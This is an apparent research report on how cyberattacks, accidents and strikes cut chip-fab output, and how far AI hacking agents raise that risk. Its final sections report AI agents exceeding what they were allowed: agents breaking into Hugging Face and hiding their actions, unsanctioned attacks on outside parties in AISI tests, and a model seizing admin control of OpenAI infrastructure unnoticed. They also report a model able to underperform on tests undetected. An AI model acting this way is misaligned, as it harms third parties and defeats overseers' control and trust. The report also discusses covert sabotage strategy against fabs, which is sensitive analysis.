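The stoppages lasted from days to weeks. A fab that loses a full week of production and never makes it up loses about 2% of its annual output. That matters when every wafer already has a buyer, but changing a government's policy on something it cares about would take months of shortage. To cause a shortage that long, an attacker would have to strike repeatedly, hit many plants together, or cause damage that engineers could not repair by restoring their computers. TSMC's infection shows that malware can spread between plants, but no public case involves repeated attacks or damage of that kind.

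Only the MKS attack clearly passed a large loss on to a customer. It is the most relevant of these cases for an attacker who wants leverage, because the customer took that loss without any intrusion into its own network. Foxconn's customers may also have waited longer for their servers, but none of them is known to have reported a loss. TSMC's customers received late deliveries in 2018, and the company's finance chief said TSMC would owe them no contractual penalties.

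In every case where production is known to have stopped, the cause was criminal or accidental. The 2018 TSMC case best shows how little skill a disruption can require. Malware more than a year old, for which Microsoft had already issued a fix, interrupted some of the most advanced fabs in the world without anyone directing it. A competent attacker might cause more disruption. But TSMC has since closed that gap, so a deliberate attack today would be harder than the accident suggests.

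### What the sample leaves out

Companies control much of what outsiders learn about these incidents, and they often disclose it late. Foxconn took eleven days to call its problem a cyberattack. Advantest was breached in February and began telling people in October that the intruders had stolen their personal information (Kovacs, 2026, *Advantest Discloses Data Breach Months After Ransomware Attack*). Investigations take time, so late disclosure isn't necessarily dishonest. But because of it, the early reports that most summaries rely on tend to make the incidents look smaller than they were.

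In company reports, a "material" loss is one important enough to affect an investor's decision, so the threshold rises with the size of the company. Foxconn could lose every AI server that one campus makes in a week and truthfully call the loss immaterial, though it might matter a great deal to the cloud company waiting for those servers. A government estimating the effect on AI would need to know how many accelerators were delayed, and companies do not publish that number.

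The public cases are also a small fraction of the attacks. Help Net Security's *Japanese chip-testing toolmaker Advantest suffers ransomware attack* (2026) reports that the industrial security company Dragos counted more than 3,300 industrial organisations hit by ransomware in a year, over two-thirds of them manufacturers. Besides the companies already named, TechRadar's *Major Japanese semiconductor supplier hit by ransomware attack* lists Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, and Foxsemicon, a Taiwanese equipment maker, among the industry's victims. Murata's *Notice Regarding Unauthorized Access to Our IT Environment (Second Update)* (2026) describes an intrusion into an internal information-sharing system at the Japanese component maker. By comparison, few chip firms have admitted losing production. Fabs may defend themselves better than other factories, or they may disclose less. The public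 cases also leave out failed attacks, which makes the industry look more vulnerable than it is.

Criminal attacks are a poor guide to what a hostile state would do. A ransomware gang sells recovery, so it has a reason to leave the victim able to recover and nothing to gain from hurting a plant that has paid. A state that wanted lasting damage would have no such restraint. It could also wait until demand was high and spare capacity low, when a stoppage would do the most harm, whereas the attack on X-FAB came just as the company was about to close its fabs anyway. But a state has to worry about retaliation, which criminals in a friendly jurisdiction mostly don't. The recorded outages are better treated as typical of what a moderately skilled attacker causes while trying to get paid than as an upper limit on what a state could do.

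The victims' own decisions also partly determined how long the outages lasted. X-FAB stopped lines that might have kept running, and a cautious company will restart slowly after any serious intrusion. An attacker who convinced engineers not to trust their machines might therefore keep a fab idle for longer than the physical damage required. That would suit a coercer, because the damage would be reversible and the victim would shut down most of the production itself.

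### Security since 2018

TSMC introduced an automated system to block the installation of unprotected machines, the mistake that had caused its outage. It also strengthened its firewalls and network controls to make it harder for malware to spread between machines and fabs. The second measure matters more for coercion, because a well-divided network may confine the damage to one plant even if an intruder gets in.

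TSMC and the Industrial Technology Research Institute, a Taiwanese government-backed laboratory, then led the drafting of a security standard for new fab equipment, which the trade association SEMI published in January 2022 as E187. It requires equipment makers to use an operating system that still receives security updates, protect the machine's network connections, defend it against malware and have it keep logs the owner can use to investigate an incident. A companion standard, E188, covers keeping malware out while suppliers deliver, install and service the equipment. Had these standards been in place, the supplier would have been expected to find the malware on TSMC's new machine before shipping it.

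SEMI also runs a cybersecurity consortium in which chipmakers and equipment companies work on shared problems. The consortium helped the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adapt its general cybersecurity framework to chipmaking. The resulting draft profile, published in February 2025, sorts security work into six functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) and helps a company decide which tasks matter most in a fab. The standards and the profile are voluntary, but a chipmaker can make E187 binding on a supplier by writing it into a purchase contract. Large buyers such as TSMC have the bargaining power to do so.

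There is little evidence that any of these measures work. There appears to be no public comparison of incident rates between plants that follow the standards and plants that don't. TSMC has not reported another malware outbreak that stopped its fabs, which is encouraging, but such outbreaks were already rare. If they happened at random once every ten years on average, there would be about a 45% chance of eight years without one, even if security had not improved.

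Advantest kept producing in 2026, whereas X-FAB stopped all production in 2020, but this is only weak evidence that companies have become better at containing attacks. The firms and intruders were different, and Foxconn lost its Wisconsin production less than three months after Advantest's success. In July, *AI era accelerates Foxconn's shift to global 24-hour cybersecurity coverage* (Lee, 2026) described how Foxconn was using AI and security teams in Asia, Europe and the Americas to watch its systems around the clock. WhiteArmor's breach came to light that autumn. Production continued this time, perhaps because of better defence or only because the group was after data.

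Old equipment is the hardest weakness to remove. Fab machines can stay in service for decades, long after support for their control software ends, and a standard for new machines doesn't protect those already installed. In 2018 TSMC still had machines running Windows 7, for which Microsoft ended general support in January 2020. Wei explained that updating the machines required the equipment maker's cooperation and could happen only while they were idle, and fabs try to avoid idle time.

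The plants that make AI chips have an advantage here because a 2-nanometre fab has much newer equipment than X-FAB's plants do. But TSMC's newest fabs were the slowest to recover from its 2018 malware outbreak, so newer equipment does not guarantee a quick recovery. Nvidia's accelerators also depend on memory, packaging and component suppliers whose machines and security budgets vary widely. After the outbreak, TSMC warned investors that it could not rule out further malware attacks or guarantee that every outside service provider would meet its security requirements.

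## Accidents, power cuts and strikes: how fabs lose output and recover

Fires, storms, earthquakes and strikes also stop fabs, and the worst of these outages have lasted longer than any publicly known cyber outage at a chipmaker. They are natural experiments, because engineers usually know the cause and the owner often has to tell investors the cost.

### Two kinds of lost wafers

A halted fab starts no new wafers and may have to scrap some already in process. A fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month, about the size of TSMC's largest sites, and takes three months to finish each one would have about 300,000 in process. If it stopped for a week and had to scrap 5% of them, it would lose about 23,000 starts and 15,000 part-finished wafers, a total of 38,000, or eleven and a half days of normal output. Tech Times' *Samsung's 50,000-Worker Walkout Begins May 21* (2026) values a wafer in process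 at about $20,000, which would make the scrapped wafers worth about $300 million.

Production also takes time to climb back to normal after a halt. With that included, the loss is roughly

$$L = h + \frac{r}{2} + sT$$

where L is the loss in days of normal output, h is the length of the halt in days, r is the number of days output takes to recover, s is the share of work in progress that the fab scraps, and T is the cycle time in days. The recovery counts for half because output that rises steadily from zero to normal is, on average, half of normal. The example above has h = 7, r = 0, s = 0.05 and T = 90, which gives 11.5.

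Because the cycle time is so long, a fab loses nearly a day of output for each extra 1% of wafers scrapped. At about 8%, scrapping accounts for as much lost output as the week's halt. A fab that lost every wafer inside it would lose three months of output even if it reopened the next morning.

The losses reach customers at different times. During a complete halt, no finished wafers leave the fab, so deliveries fall almost at once. The scrapped wafers were at every stage of production, so the resulting shortfall is spread over the following three months. If the fab starts no new wafers but finishes those already in production, deliveries stay steady for about three months and then drop.

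How many wafers survive a stoppage depends heavily on how much warning the fab gets. A wafer interrupted mid-step may be left with a half-made layer, and some steps have to follow each other within hours because the exposed surface reacts with the air. With notice, engineers can stop feeding in new wafers and bring the others to a point where they can safely wait. Tech Times reports that a clean stop takes at least a week to prepare.

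Restarting a fab is slow even when nothing is broken. Arun Mampazhy, an independent semiconductor analyst, told Business Today that engineers sometimes run test wafers through a machine and check the results before processing real ones. In the same article, Danish Faruqui, head of the consultancy Fab Economics, estimated that after a seven-day strike, a fab making older 28-nanometre chips would need two weeks to recover and a 3-nanometre fab would need four to six weeks. If output rises steadily during recovery and the fab scraps 5% of its wafers, the older fab loses about 18 days of output and the newer one 25 to 33 days. These figures rest on a consultant's estimates, not measurements, and some evidence from earthquakes points the other way.

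Catching up is slow too, even for a fab with spare capacity. A fab that can run 5% above its usual rate needs almost eight months to make up the eleven and a half days lost in the first example.

### What past stoppages cost

The table lists the main public cases by date. The loss figures measure different things (delayed sales, extra costs, wafers), so they can't be ranked directly.

| Event | Cause | Interruption | Reported loss |
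|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, January 2019 | Contaminated chemical | None; the fab kept running | About $550 million of quarterly revenue |
| Samsung, Austin, February 2021 | Power cut in a winter storm | Nearly a month | About 71,000 wafers |
| Renesas, Japan, March 2021 | Fire | About four weeks to restart, over three months to full recovery | No comparable figure |
| TSMC, Taiwan, April 2024 | Earthquake | Over 70% of machines back within 10 hours | About NT$3 billion |
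| Samsung, South Korea, April 2026 | One-day labour action | Part of one shift's output | No figure published |
| Vanguard, Taiwan, August 2026 | Roof fire | No major effect | None reported |
| Intel, Israel, October 2026 | Explosion | About two weeks | About $600 million of revenue over two quarters |

Physical damage explains much of the difference in recovery times. A March 2021 fire at Renesas, a Japanese company that makes control chips for cars, began in one machine and burned only part of a clean room. Renesas still needed about four weeks to restart and more than three months to return to its earlier output, because it had to replace burnt machines and clean soot out of the building. Equipment makers and car companies sent people to help, and the recovery would probably have been slower without them.

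In February 2021, a winter storm overwhelmed the Texas power grid, and the local utility asked Samsung to shut down its plant in Austin. Samsung had some warning and there was no fire, but Business Today reports that the plant was still offline for nearly a month. A long power cut stops the pumps, air filters and climate control as well as the production machines, and staff then have to clean and recheck much of the plant. Samsung later told investors that it had lost about 71,000 wafers, worth 300 to 400 billion won (around $300 million).

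The earthquake that struck Taiwan on 3 April 2024, which Taiwan's weather agency measured at magnitude 7.2, did much less damage. TSMC said it had restored more than 70% of its machines within ten hours, and more than 80% at newer fabs. It scrapped some wafers but found no damage to its EUV machines, and it put the loss at about NT$3 billion, or a little over $90 million. This is the best public evidence that leading-edge fabs can recover quickly, and it fits poorly with Faruqui's estimate that the newest fabs take the longest. But engineers returned to work within hours of the earthquake, so it is weaker evidence about recovery from a strike that keeps them away for a week.

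The 70% figure is also a less reliable guide to output than it appears. A wafer has to pass through hundreds of steps in order, so a few stopped machines can hold up a line even when most are running. If the missing 30% included half of the machines for one essential step, and that step had no spare capacity before, the whole line could run at only about half speed.

### The explosion at Intel's Fab 28

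The most recent large accident happened in mid-October 2026, when a gas cylinder exploded as workers unloaded it from a truck at Intel's Fab 28 in Kiryat Gat, Israel. Intel has published enough to separate some of the costs. The blast killed two people, and Globes' *Kiryat Gat explosion proves costly for Intel* calls the damage the worst documented at any Intel factory. Tom's Hardware's *Two killed, one seriously hurt in explosion at Intel's chip plant* reports that the fire involved a gas used mainly to clean chipmaking machines, and that the police commander at the scene saw no sign of a crime.

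The fab was closed for about two weeks. The Straits Times' *Intel shares drop 21% on Israel factory blast, PC weakness* reports that David Zinsner, Intel's finance chief, expected production to restart by 1 November and the closure to reduce revenue by about $300 million in the fourth quarter and by a similar amount in the first quarter of 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Deadly Intel Fab 28 explosion causes two-week shutdown* describes six months of disruption to server chips, which refers to the two quarters of reduced shipments, not a six-month closure. A two-week halt affects two quarters because wafers that were early in production when the line stopped would have become finished chips months later.

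The $300 million in missing revenue is about 2% of the $15–16 billion that Intel (2026) forecast for the fourth quarter. Zinsner also expected the accident to lower that quarter's gross margin by about two percentage points. If Intel's factory costs stayed the same, the missing revenue would explain only about 1.2 points of that. As a rough estimate, the rest would come to a little over $100 million, which could be scrapped wafers, repairs or both. Zinsner called his figures preliminary because Intel was still sorting usable wafers from unusable ones at the end of October.

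The 21% fall in Intel's share price after the announcement is a poor measure of the damage from the explosion. The midpoint of Intel's revenue forecast was about $1.6 billion below analysts' expectations, and the explosion accounted for less than a fifth of that gap. Weak PC sales probably worried investors more.

Fab 28 makes laptop and server processors on an older process called Intel 7, for which capacity was already tight before the accident. Intel has newer fabs in Ireland and the United States, but they can't simply take over chips designed for an older process. This is discouraging for TSMC's customers, because Intel has several large fabs and still expected to lose sales for two quarters after one of them closed for two weeks.

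Large accidents like Intel's are widely reported, while small ones get little attention outside the trade press, so a typical accident probably does less damage than the well-known ones. *Vanguard says Taoyuan fab fire did not disrupt production* (Chen, 2026), for example, describes a fire on the roof of a Taiwanese fab in August that led to an evacuation but had no major effect on output.

### Samsung's strike and the threat of a longer one

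On 23 April 2026, about 40,000 Samsung workers attended a rally over bonuses. The union said that output fell by 58.1% on the contract lines, which make chips for other companies, and by 18.4% on the memory lines. Rambler's *Забастовка в Южной Корее ударила по производству чипов Samsung*, which relays a Reuters report, says that the drop was in the night shift, one of three in a day, while Channel 24's *Компанія Samsung втратила 58% виробництва чипів за один день* presents it as the loss for the whole day. If the other two shifts ran normally, the contract lines lost about 19% of a day's output and the memory lines 6%, and other shifts could make up part of that loss. Samsung neither confirmed nor denied the union's figures, and the union had reason to make the effect look large.

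The difference between Samsung's memory and contract lines is useful even if the exact numbers are wrong. Channel 24 explains that the memory lines are highly automated, while the contract lines need more labour. Mampazhy points out that people still carry out quality checks at various points, and the line won't proceed without those checks. An automated fab can therefore lose production when workers are absent, although how much it loses varies with the product.

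The union then planned an 18-day strike from 21 May to 7 June. By 14 May Samsung had already cut the number of new wafers, put some machines on standby and begun shifting production towards HBM and its most advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung starts winding down chip production six days before planned 18-day strike*. An analyst at KB Securities, a Korean brokerage, expected restarting after the strike to take another two to three weeks. Including the wind-down, production would have been below normal for about six weeks. JPMorgan estimated possible losses of up to 43 trillion won ($28 billion).

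The two sides settled, so these forecasts were never tested. South Korea's prime minister had warned that the government might use emergency powers to impose mediation. Samsung then agreed to put 10.5% of its semiconductor operating profit into special bonuses; the union had asked for 15% of operating profit.

The Samsung dispute is the clearest recent example of someone winning a concession by threatening to stop chip production. The union could announce its demand, the strike date and the conditions for calling it off, with little danger of the scale of retaliation a state would face. It was also bargaining with the company that owned the fabs and could pay. A foreign government demanding a change in Taiwan's policy would have none of these advantages, but its threat alone might also reduce output, as the union's did when Samsung took precautions.

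Those precautions would also reduce the effect on AI. A fab with a week's notice can save wafers and give its remaining capacity to the most profitable products, which in 2026 are largely AI chips. A coercer who sets a clear deadline therefore gives the fab time to prepare. If the coercer keeps the date vague, the company must either run normally and accept the risk or lose output to precautions against an attack that may never come.

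### When the fab keeps running but the chips are bad

A fab can also lose output without stopping, if fewer of the dies on each wafer work. The simplest model of yield assumes that small defects land on the wafer at random and that one defect is enough to ruin a die:

$$Y = e^{-A \times D}$$

A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit of area, so A × D is the average number of defects on a die. Y is the probability that a die has no defects. Y is lower for large dies because they have more area where a defect can occur.

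Suppose D doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 defects per square centimetre. The table shows the effect on a 1 cm² die, about the size of a phone processor, and on an 8 cm² die, about the size of the main die in a large accelerator. The last row shows a version of the large die with built-in spare parts.

| Die | Yield at D = 0.1 | Yield at D = 0.2 | Good dies lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm² | 90% | 82% | about 10% |
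| 8 cm² | 45% | 20% | about 55% |
| 8 cm², with spares covering 6 cm² | 82% | 67% | about 18% |

With the same deterioration, the accelerator maker would lose more than half of its good dies and the phone maker a tenth. An attacker who lowered the quality of a whole process would therefore reduce the output of AI chips most, even without targeting them.

In practice the difference is smaller, because companies often sell accelerators with faulty parts disabled. The full design behind Nvidia's H100, for example, has 144 identical computing blocks, and the version for large servers has 132 of them switched on. A defect in a spare block does no harm. The last row of the table assumes that spares cover any defect in three-quarters of the die, so only defects in the other 2 cm² ruin it. Real defects also tend to cluster, which leaves more dies untouched than the formula predicts.

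However, spare blocks help only against scattered defects. If a machine makes every line on the wafer slightly too thin, all the blocks on a die may fail, and switching off a few will not make the die usable.

The best-known real case of quality loss is TSMC's photoresist contamination of January 2019. Engineers at one of its fabs in Tainan noticed lower yields than expected and traced the problem to a batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating. The supplier had treated one ingredient incorrectly, which left an unwanted material in the coating. TSMC had to scrap the affected wafers and estimated that the problem would reduce that quarter's revenue by about $550 million. It expected to make up the sales in the next quarter, so much of that revenue was delayed rather than lost. The final loss was about $110 million, around a fifth of the revenue figure.

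That was more than the 2018 malware outbreak cost, even though the fab never stopped. Staff notice within minutes when malware stops a machine, but they may not detect a bad coating until a measurement many steps later. Until then, the fab keeps doing expensive work on wafers that it will have to throw away.

How long a fault goes undetected can matter more than the fault itself. In the example fab, about 3,300 wafers pass through each step every day. If a fault at one step ruins all of them and engineers find it the next day, the fab loses 3,300 wafers. If the step comes halfway through the three-month cycle and the fault appears only in the final electrical tests, the fab will have ruined about 150,000 wafers, or a month and a half of production, before anyone knows. Fabs inspect samples after many steps to avoid this, so losses on that scale are unlikely unless the inspections miss the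 fault.

The more severe a saboteur makes a fault, the more damage it does per day, but the sooner engineers notice it. Faults are easier to notice in accelerators because their dies are large. A doubling of defects that lowers a phone chip's yield from 90% to 82% might look like ordinary variation for a while, but it could lower an accelerator's yield from 45% to 20%, which would not. A milder fault can last longer but does less damage. If covert sabotage lowered a fab's yield from 80% to 72% for two months, the fab would lose about six days of output, less than if an open attack halted it for a week.

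### How far accidents resemble attacks

The output lost to a cyberattack, like that lost to an accident, power cut or strike, depends on how long production stops and how many wafers are ruined. Engineers would also have to check the machines before restarting, probably more thoroughly after an intrusion than after a strike.

But a cyber operation may leave the equipment unharmed, in which case Renesas's three months would be a poor guide to the recovery time. The power, air filters and gas supplies may also keep running, which would give the wafers a better chance of surviving than they had in Austin. X-FAB expected no damage to its work in progress after the 2020 ransomware attack. The earthquake and the labour action are closer comparisons for an attack that leaves equipment and utilities intact, and they suggest losses of days to weeks per halt. An operation that damaged machines or cut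 power for a long time would be more like the fire or the storm.

An attack on several fabs at once could also slow each recovery. Renesas recovered with the help of outside engineers, and there might not be enough of them to repair many fabs at the same time.

The biggest difference from an accident is that an attacker can adapt to the repair and strike again. If an attacker halts the example fab for a week, recovery takes two weeks, and the fab scraps 5% of its wafers, the formula gives a loss of about 18.5 days of output. Four such attacks in a year would cut output by 74 days, a fifth of annual production, even though no single halt lasts longer than Intel's. This calculation assumes that the attacker gets in every time and that the defenders learn nothing from earlier attacks. The second assumption is weaker, because the first halt would bring in investigators and give the fab's owner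 a strong reason to rebuild the systems the attacker had used.

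## Tests of AI systems in cyber operations

To cut a fab's output for months, an attacker would have to stop it repeatedly or stop several plants at once, and either would take a lot of skilled work. AI systems that can hack on their own might reduce that burden. They could make each intrusion cheaper, make it faster, let one operator run many at a time, or let people with little training attempt what now takes experts. Published tests bear on all four possibilities, but none took place in a fab or a realistic copy of one.

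### Results on simulated networks

The most useful tests come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced AI models. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model can attempt a long intrusion from start to finish. The range with the longest record is The Last Ones. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes it as a company network with four sections and about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours.

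The model's goal is to steal data from a protected database. It starts with access to the network and ordinary security tools, then works alone. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that each run could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

No model finished this range until April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 runs, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then finished 2 of 10 runs, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 of 10 for a later version of Mythos Preview and 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Ten runs are too few for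 a precise comparison, since a model that finishes 3 of them could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. Still, performance clearly improved overall, and by July GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were completing nearly all of the simulation.

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, is more relevant to factories because it simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Neither Mythos Preview nor GPT-5.5 completed it in April. AISI noted that Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so its failure was little evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment. The later version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs in May, which appears to be the latest published result.

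A third range, Zero Energy, is much harder. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes it as a simulated company that does sensitive commercial research, with three separately managed networks and software that monitors each machine for intruders. AISI did not deliberately build an attack route into it. The models had no login credentials and were told only their goal, to gain administrator control of the research network's Windows systems. AISI spent five months on the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

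On 1 December AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it. The table's run counts for Zero Energy come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Reported (2026) | Range | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| April | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 | None |
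| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11, plus one cut short by a fault |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Some test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, one of the usual Windows protections was not running, and nobody was on duty to respond to an alarm. A configuration error also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on security, said the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security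 Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI has its own scale for dangerous capabilities, and Critical is the top level. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, the company placed GPT-6 Astra at that level for cybersecurity, the first model to reach it. A model qualifies if it meets either of two conditions:

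- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and develop working attacks on them without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish when given only a general goal.

The published evidence on Astra concerns browsers and operating systems. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser into the computer running it, and took full control of a hardened operating system starting from an ordinary user's account. Factory controllers could count as critical systems under OpenAI's definition, but the company's announcement describes no test on them.

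OpenAI released two more models at the Critical level in November, GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol. *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (Infobae, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra could run code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts on recently disclosed browser flaws, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Irregular, an outside testing firm, found that GPT-6.2 Astra could discover and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. But no model succeeded against a fully protected target, and Irregular's 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reads Irregular's results as showing no improvement over GPT-6 Astra.

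These tests could also understate what the models can do. AISI treats its results as a minimum because better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could improve them. Models may also underperform on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could do this without detection when testers pushed it to, although OpenAI found little sign that it breaks safety rules unprompted more often than its predecessor.

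### Cost, speed, scale and skill

The median successful run on Zero Energy cost $168 in tokens with GPT-6.2 Astra, down from $429 with a model released less than three months earlier. The fastest run cost about $50. These figures leave out the spying, preparation and initial access that a real operation would need, which probably cost far more. A few hundred dollars matters little to a state that employs full-time hackers, so the main benefit of cheap runs for a state is that it can afford many failed attempts.

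The systems have also become faster. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to solve a task that might take a human expert about 12 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, down from 42.6 for GPT-6 Astra. Speed helps a state more after the first stoppage, when it has to return before the defenders finish rebuilding their systems, than during the first intrusion, because saving a day matters little in a campaign planned over months.

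AISI also measures the length of the hacking tasks that models can handle, based on how long human experts need for the same work. In February it estimated that the length of task the best models complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. However, the test set contains only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tests can no longer show the longest task that models can handle.

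The number of simultaneous operations matters most for coercion, because a fab loses only days or weeks of output from a single halt. An operator can start a hundred copies of a model as easily as one, but that does not give the attacker a hundred ways in. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of stopping each of five plants in a given month (the numbers are invented). If the plants are independent, the attacker has an 83% chance of stopping at least one but only about a 0.2% chance of stopping all five. If the plants share a weakness that opens them all, the chance of stopping all five is 30%. AI makes it practical to try every plant at once, but how many stop together depends largely on how the company has divided its networks.

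AI has clearly reduced the skill needed for an attack, at least for the part that takes place inside an office network. The models that solved Zero Energy worked out their own methods from a one-line goal. Companies try to keep this ability from attackers. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick its models into helping with hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. The Decoder reports that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in AISI's hacking tests, and Haigh expects them to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027.

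If AI makes hacking skill more widely available, it would help small states and criminal gangs more than China, whose hackers have already shown they can stay inside chip companies' networks for years. China also needs American models less. Both open-weight models in AISI's comparison, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, are Chinese.

### Agents that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI says this happened during a test of the agents' hacking ability. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws* reports that roughly 700 agents took part, communicated with one another and tried to hide their actions. The incident is strong evidence that agents can break into a working company's systems, and that hundreds of them can take part in one attack. It is weaker evidence that they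 could break into fabs, because Hugging Face runs a service that anyone can reach over the internet.

AISI had a similar problem on a smaller scale. During 122 test runs of seven models on two of its ranges, some agents acted against people and organisations outside the test. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* reports 19 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI knew of no resulting harm.

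Agents like these are a liability for a state that wants to coerce. The state has to hurt the target it chose, by roughly the amount it intended, and then stop if the other side gives in. Agents that enter the networks of a hospital or a neutral country could turn a limited threat into a much larger dispute.

Newer models may be easier to control. In simulated tests based on the Hugging Face breach, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time when its safeguards were off, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But Yeni Şafak also reports that an experimental version of Astra gained administrator control over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure during internal testing, and that staff did not notice immediately.

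Hackers also appear to have used agents deliberately against Taiwan. Sen, in *TSMC Confirms Employee Data Leak Through Cloud Provider*, cites a report by the Israeli company Dream that suspected China-linked hackers ran up to eight agents at once over four days in July. Dream says they compromised at least 85 government accounts, took more than 2,500 personnel records and later targeted the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. This is probably the campaign that Taiwan's digital ministry said its agencies had handled. The targeting of energy companies is worrying because fabs need steady power, but Sen mentions no power cut.

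### From the network to the wafers

An intruder can sometimes stop a factory without understanding what it makes. X-FAB and Foxconn both lost production after attacks on their IT systems, and X-FAB halted its lines itself. AI that makes such intrusions easier would therefore make stoppages of days or weeks more likely, even if it had no chip expertise.

Causing lasting damage of a predictable size is much harder, and no public test has measured whether AI can do it. The Last Ones ends with stolen data, and Zero Energy ends when the model gains administrator control. Cooling Tower involves industrial equipment, but in a short simulation with no staff. AISI notes that its earlier ranges have no active defenders and that models are not penalized for setting off alarms. A fab has staff on duty day and night who constantly measure the product, and they would investigate a drop in yield even if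 they did not suspect an intruder.

The attacker would also need to know how the fab works. Its machines run specialised software from many suppliers, and its process settings are trade secrets that a model could not learn from public text. A state that had stolen process documents would know more, but the documents might be out of date because engineers keep adjusting the process.

The Astra models overcame unfamiliar defences on Zero Energy by forming hypotheses and testing them. That works well on a computer network, where an experiment often produces a result within seconds. In a fab, the effect of a change may not appear for weeks, and a faster model can't shorten the wait because it doesn't speed up the wafers' progress through the fab. The effect then appears only in measurements, which the intruder may be unable to see. A failed experiment might also spoil wafers and alert the engineers.

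This uncertainty matters more to a coercer than to a saboteur, who may be content with any loss. An attack meant to cut output by a tenth for a month could have no visible effect, which would put no pressure on anyone, or it could do a year's damage, which might provoke the armed response that the coercer wanted to avoid.

There are reasons not to rely too heavily on these obstacles. AISI's experts expected Zero Energy to last much longer than it did. BCS, the British professional body for computing, reported from an interview with the intelligence agency GCHQ that industrial systems can be easier to attack than office networks once an intruder reaches them, because their designers often did not have security in mind. The obstacles are also better evidence about covert, finely adjusted sabotage than about a crude attempt to do as much harm as possible.

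### AI in defence

System owners can use the same models to find flaws. In a two-week exercise, AISI used several models to search a test copy of its own research platform, then fixed the real problems they found. In Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*, the NCSC's Paul Chichester said the British government was finding flaws that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to discover. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it also started an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure important software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating the danger, partly because GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of tests.

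There appears to be no public information on whether TSMC, the big memory makers or Taiwan's government have access to the least restricted models. Anyone with a suitable subscription can use GPT-6.2 Astra, but its default safeguards block some legitimate security work. Infobae reports that it is also less useful than GPT-6 Astra for the security tasks it does allow. At launch, OpenAI planned to limit the version that refuses fewer requests to a small, separately approved group. A chipmaker outside that group would have to defend itself with a weaker tool, although a foreign attacker might have the same problem.

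Access also depends on the American government. The US Department of Commerce introduced a licensing requirement in June 2026. In a paper publicised by the University of Surrey, researchers then advised governments to list the loss of frontier AI among their national risks and to negotiate guarantees of access with other governments. They were writing about Britain, but Taiwan also relies on American companies for the strongest models. A chipmaker could avoid this problem, and keep its confidential code private, by running an open-weight model on its own computers, but that model would be several months behind the best.

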